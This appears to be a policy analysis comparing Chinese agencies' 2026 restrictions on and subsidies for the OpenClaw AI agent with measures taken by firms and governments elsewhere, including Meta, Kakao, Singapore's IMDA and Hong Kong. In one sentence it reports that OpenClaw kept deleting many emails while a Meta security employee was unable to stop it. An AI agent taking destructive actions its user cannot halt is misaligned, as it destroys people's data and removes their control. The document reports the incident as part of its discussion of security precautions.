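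The division-of-labour explanation can be tested if it predicts that Beijing will leave districts alone while they stay within its limits, and that later national policy will use something the districts learned. The first prediction seems to have held so far, as there is no report of Beijing ordering a district to withdraw its package. The second has little support, since officials presented the Implementation Opinions as a way to carry out AI Plus. It is also unclear whether most of the OpenClaw packages ever took effect, so there may have been nothing to learn from.

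Central officials sometimes take up local ideas. In October, for example, the NDRC named the Longgang scheme a model, but the scheme predates OpenClaw.

Another possible test is whether binding rules followed. Alfred Wu, an associate professor at the National University of Singapore, told Domino Theory that he expected a ministerial-level regulation on agents at some point. His forecast has partly come true. The Implementation Opinions came from the right level of government but aren't binding, while MIIT's November notice binds only the makers of phones and similar devices. This is weak evidence of a plan, because the same sequence would occur if ministries simply needed months to write rules for something new.

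### A plan, or several agencies doing their jobs?

In March, the Chinese agencies and industry groups that responded to OpenClaw each mostly addressed the people they already dealt with. MIIT's industrial security centre warned factories and the internet finance association warned banks, as each would have done without any instruction from above. The Council on Foreign Relations lists these bodies and credits China with a "coordinated regulatory apparatus", but the fact that they acted at about the same time is not evidence of coordination.

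Other details suggest that nobody was in charge of the whole response. China Policy described tacit permission for local experiments, but this is hard to distinguish from not having decided yet. The notices ranged from advice to an outright ban, and Longgang published its draft three days before CNCERT's alert. A central office managing both the subsidies and the warnings would presumably have asked Longgang to include security conditions for the software, but the draft had none.

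Coordination is easier to show later. CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association issued joint guidelines on 22 March, and the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had to agree on a single text to issue the Implementation Opinions in May. Most likely, separate agencies and districts first reacted to the craze in their usual ways, and the central government then fitted their reactions into a common policy.

### What employers elsewhere told their staff

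The Chinese notices look much less unusual beside the instructions that companies in other countries gave. In January, Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, told its 20 employees to keep the program "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts", according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, an extract from a Wired report. In the same extract, a Meta executive described telling a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

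That involved one executive and one team, but OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, described it as a ban by "major tech companies, including Meta". Coverage of the Chinese notices overstated them in much the same way.

Three South Korean internet companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had restricted OpenClaw by 8 February, according to Financial News (2026). Kakao confirmed that it had issued a notice covering its internal network and work devices, to protect company information. Bloomberg's sources described very similar measures at Chinese banks a month later, although Kakao, unlike those banks, does not answer to the Communist Party.

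Public authorities also issued warnings before the Chinese notices became known. On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority warned against OpenClaw and similar agents, citing data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access, according to PPC Land. It called such an agent a "Trojan horse" and asked users and companies to keep it off sensitive systems, as MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reported. On 25 February ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, passed on the Dutch warning and mentioned an AI security employee at Meta who could not stop OpenClaw from deleting many emails.

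| Who acted | When in 2026 | What the restriction or advice covered | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Grad's start-up | January | Company hardware and work-linked accounts | Internal message |
| A Meta executive | By mid-February | One team's regular work laptops | Internal instruction |
| Kakao | By 8 February | Internal network and work devices | Internal notice, confirmed by the company |
| Dutch data protection authority | 12 February | Sensitive systems | Public warning |
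| Chinese agencies and state firms | By 11 March | Office devices and, for some staff, personal phones | Unpublished notices |
| Hong Kong government | By 16 March | Computers on the government network | Internal reminder, confirmed by a minister |
| Singapore | May | Critical systems and devices with sensitive data | Public advice |

The press is more likely to report on employers that restrict new software than on those that ignore it, so these examples can't show that most employers outside China were cautious. Steinberger told Bloomberg that at some American companies "if you use OpenClaw, you might get fired", and he said the opposite about Chinese ones. If he is right, the Chinese notices brought state offices closer to the practice of some American firms.

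### Singapore's combination of advice and encouragement

Singapore provides the most detailed comparison with another government. On 14 May its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which drew on the experience of government agencies and companies including Microsoft, Grab and Tencent. According to the case study, a tracking service had listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, with more than 100 rated high severity and more than 10 critical.

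IMDA advises organisations not to use the open-source version in critical systems or those that handle sensitive data. It also advises against installing it on a main work or personal device that contains such data. This is stricter in one respect than the Chinese guidelines of 22 March, which offered a virtual machine or container as an alternative to a separate device. IMDA warns that either may provide too little isolation without further safeguards. It also wants a person to approve any payment, deletion of critical data or external message sent on the organisation's behalf.

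Yet the document is meant to support "safe and responsible experimentation with OpenClaw". Two weeks later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore endorsed the advice in its own advisory, which it began by acknowledging that agents offer "real productivity benefits". Singapore was promoting and restricting the same software at once, although it is not governed by a Communist Party and has no AI Plus target. This is hard to avoid because, as IMDA explains, an assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be helpful, and both make it more dangerous.

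Wanting the benefits of agents while keeping them away from sensitive data is a sensible position for any government. This is the best reason to doubt that the Chinese response reveals something peculiar to the Party.

Hong Kong supports the same point, although it is a less independent comparison because it is part of China. In October 2024, its government barred most civil servants from using WhatsApp, WeChat and Google Drive on work computers, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong bars services like WhatsApp and Google Drive from government computers*. Staff could still use them on personal devices, and managers could approve exceptions, much like the approval rule in the milder OpenClaw notices. Foreign origin can't have been the reason for the ban, since WeChat is a mainland Chinese product.

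Even the order to report existing installations has an ordinary explanation. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026), a law firm's survey of official responses, says China's cybersecurity standards committee issued draft guidelines on OpenClaw-type agents in late March. Under the draft, businesses should scan their networks for unauthorised agents and keep a central register of approved ones.

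### What caution leaves unexplained

Ordinary caution doesn't explain the subsidies. In none of the foreign examples did a local government pay companies to build on OpenClaw while other parts of the state restricted it. Singapore encouraged experiments by publishing advice, which costs far less and doesn't favour one product to the same extent. Competition between Chinese localities explains the subsidies much better, even if nobody designed that competition as a test of OpenClaw.

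Keeping such notices secret is unusual for a government but normal for an employer, and Chinese ministries and state banks were acting as employers when they told staff what to install. Outsiders know about the instruction at Meta only because an executive described it to a reporter. But the Chinese state controls a great many employers, and its decisions affect citizens whose data those offices hold. Hong Kong's technology secretary publicly explained a similar instruction within days, so it was evidently possible to give the public a reason.

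The rule on phones is also only partly distinctive, since Bloomberg's sources said it covered phones on the company's network. Some state firms reportedly went further and restricted personal devices in general, whereas Hong Kong's 2024 rule did not cover them. Singapore's advice also covers personal devices, but it is not binding.

Of the Chinese restrictions, the reported ban on military families using OpenClaw comes closest to Bloomberg's picture of a Party concerned with control. It has no equivalent among the foreign restrictions, and an ordinary employer has no authority over an employee's husband or parents. But the ban is weakly sourced, and intelligence services in other countries also worry about soldiers' relatives and their phones.

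Concern about foreign technology is the least distinctive of these features. In February 2025, South Korea followed Australia and Taiwan in blocking the Chinese model DeepSeek on official devices (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). Governments with very different political systems evidently dislike sending official data to a rival's servers. China went well beyond that in 2023 when it excluded ChatGPT from private platforms, but it did not treat OpenClaw the same way.

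### Matching the explanations to the facts

| Observation | Explained best by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some offices could approve OpenClaw | Ordinary caution | Managers commonly allow exceptions for useful software |
| Staff had to report installed copies | Ordinary caution | A security team needs an inventory |
| Districts offered subsidies within days of one another | Division of labour, if this means local rivalry | Caution gives no reason to pay, and a conflict within the Party doesn't explain why the money came from districts |
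| Private companies kept releasing versions | Division of labour or ordinary caution | A Party that feared powerful suppliers would have started with Tencent |
| State banks faced restrictions while AI Plus promoted agents in finance | Contradiction | Both policies applied to the same organisations |
| The ban reportedly covered military families | Contradiction, through its emphasis on control | It goes beyond an employer's normal authority |
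| Agencies restricted OpenClaw on office devices | All three | Fear of losing control, central limits and routine security would each lead to it |
| Several agencies issued public warnings | All three | The software had well-documented flaws |

Ordinary caution is the simplest explanation for most of the restrictions, since it assumes only that officials believed their own security alerts. Local rivalry best explains the subsidies. Together, they explain nearly everything that happened in March without assuming a master plan or a deep conflict within the Party.

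The best evidence of a contradiction is a few observations, one of which is poorly sourced. The state banks are a more substantial case because the conflict there could grow. A bank that keeps agents off its office computers for a few months while it sets up secure machines is being careful. If it still has no approved agent in 2027, when adoption is supposed to exceed 70 percent under AI Plus, its caution will be obstructing the Party's own programme.
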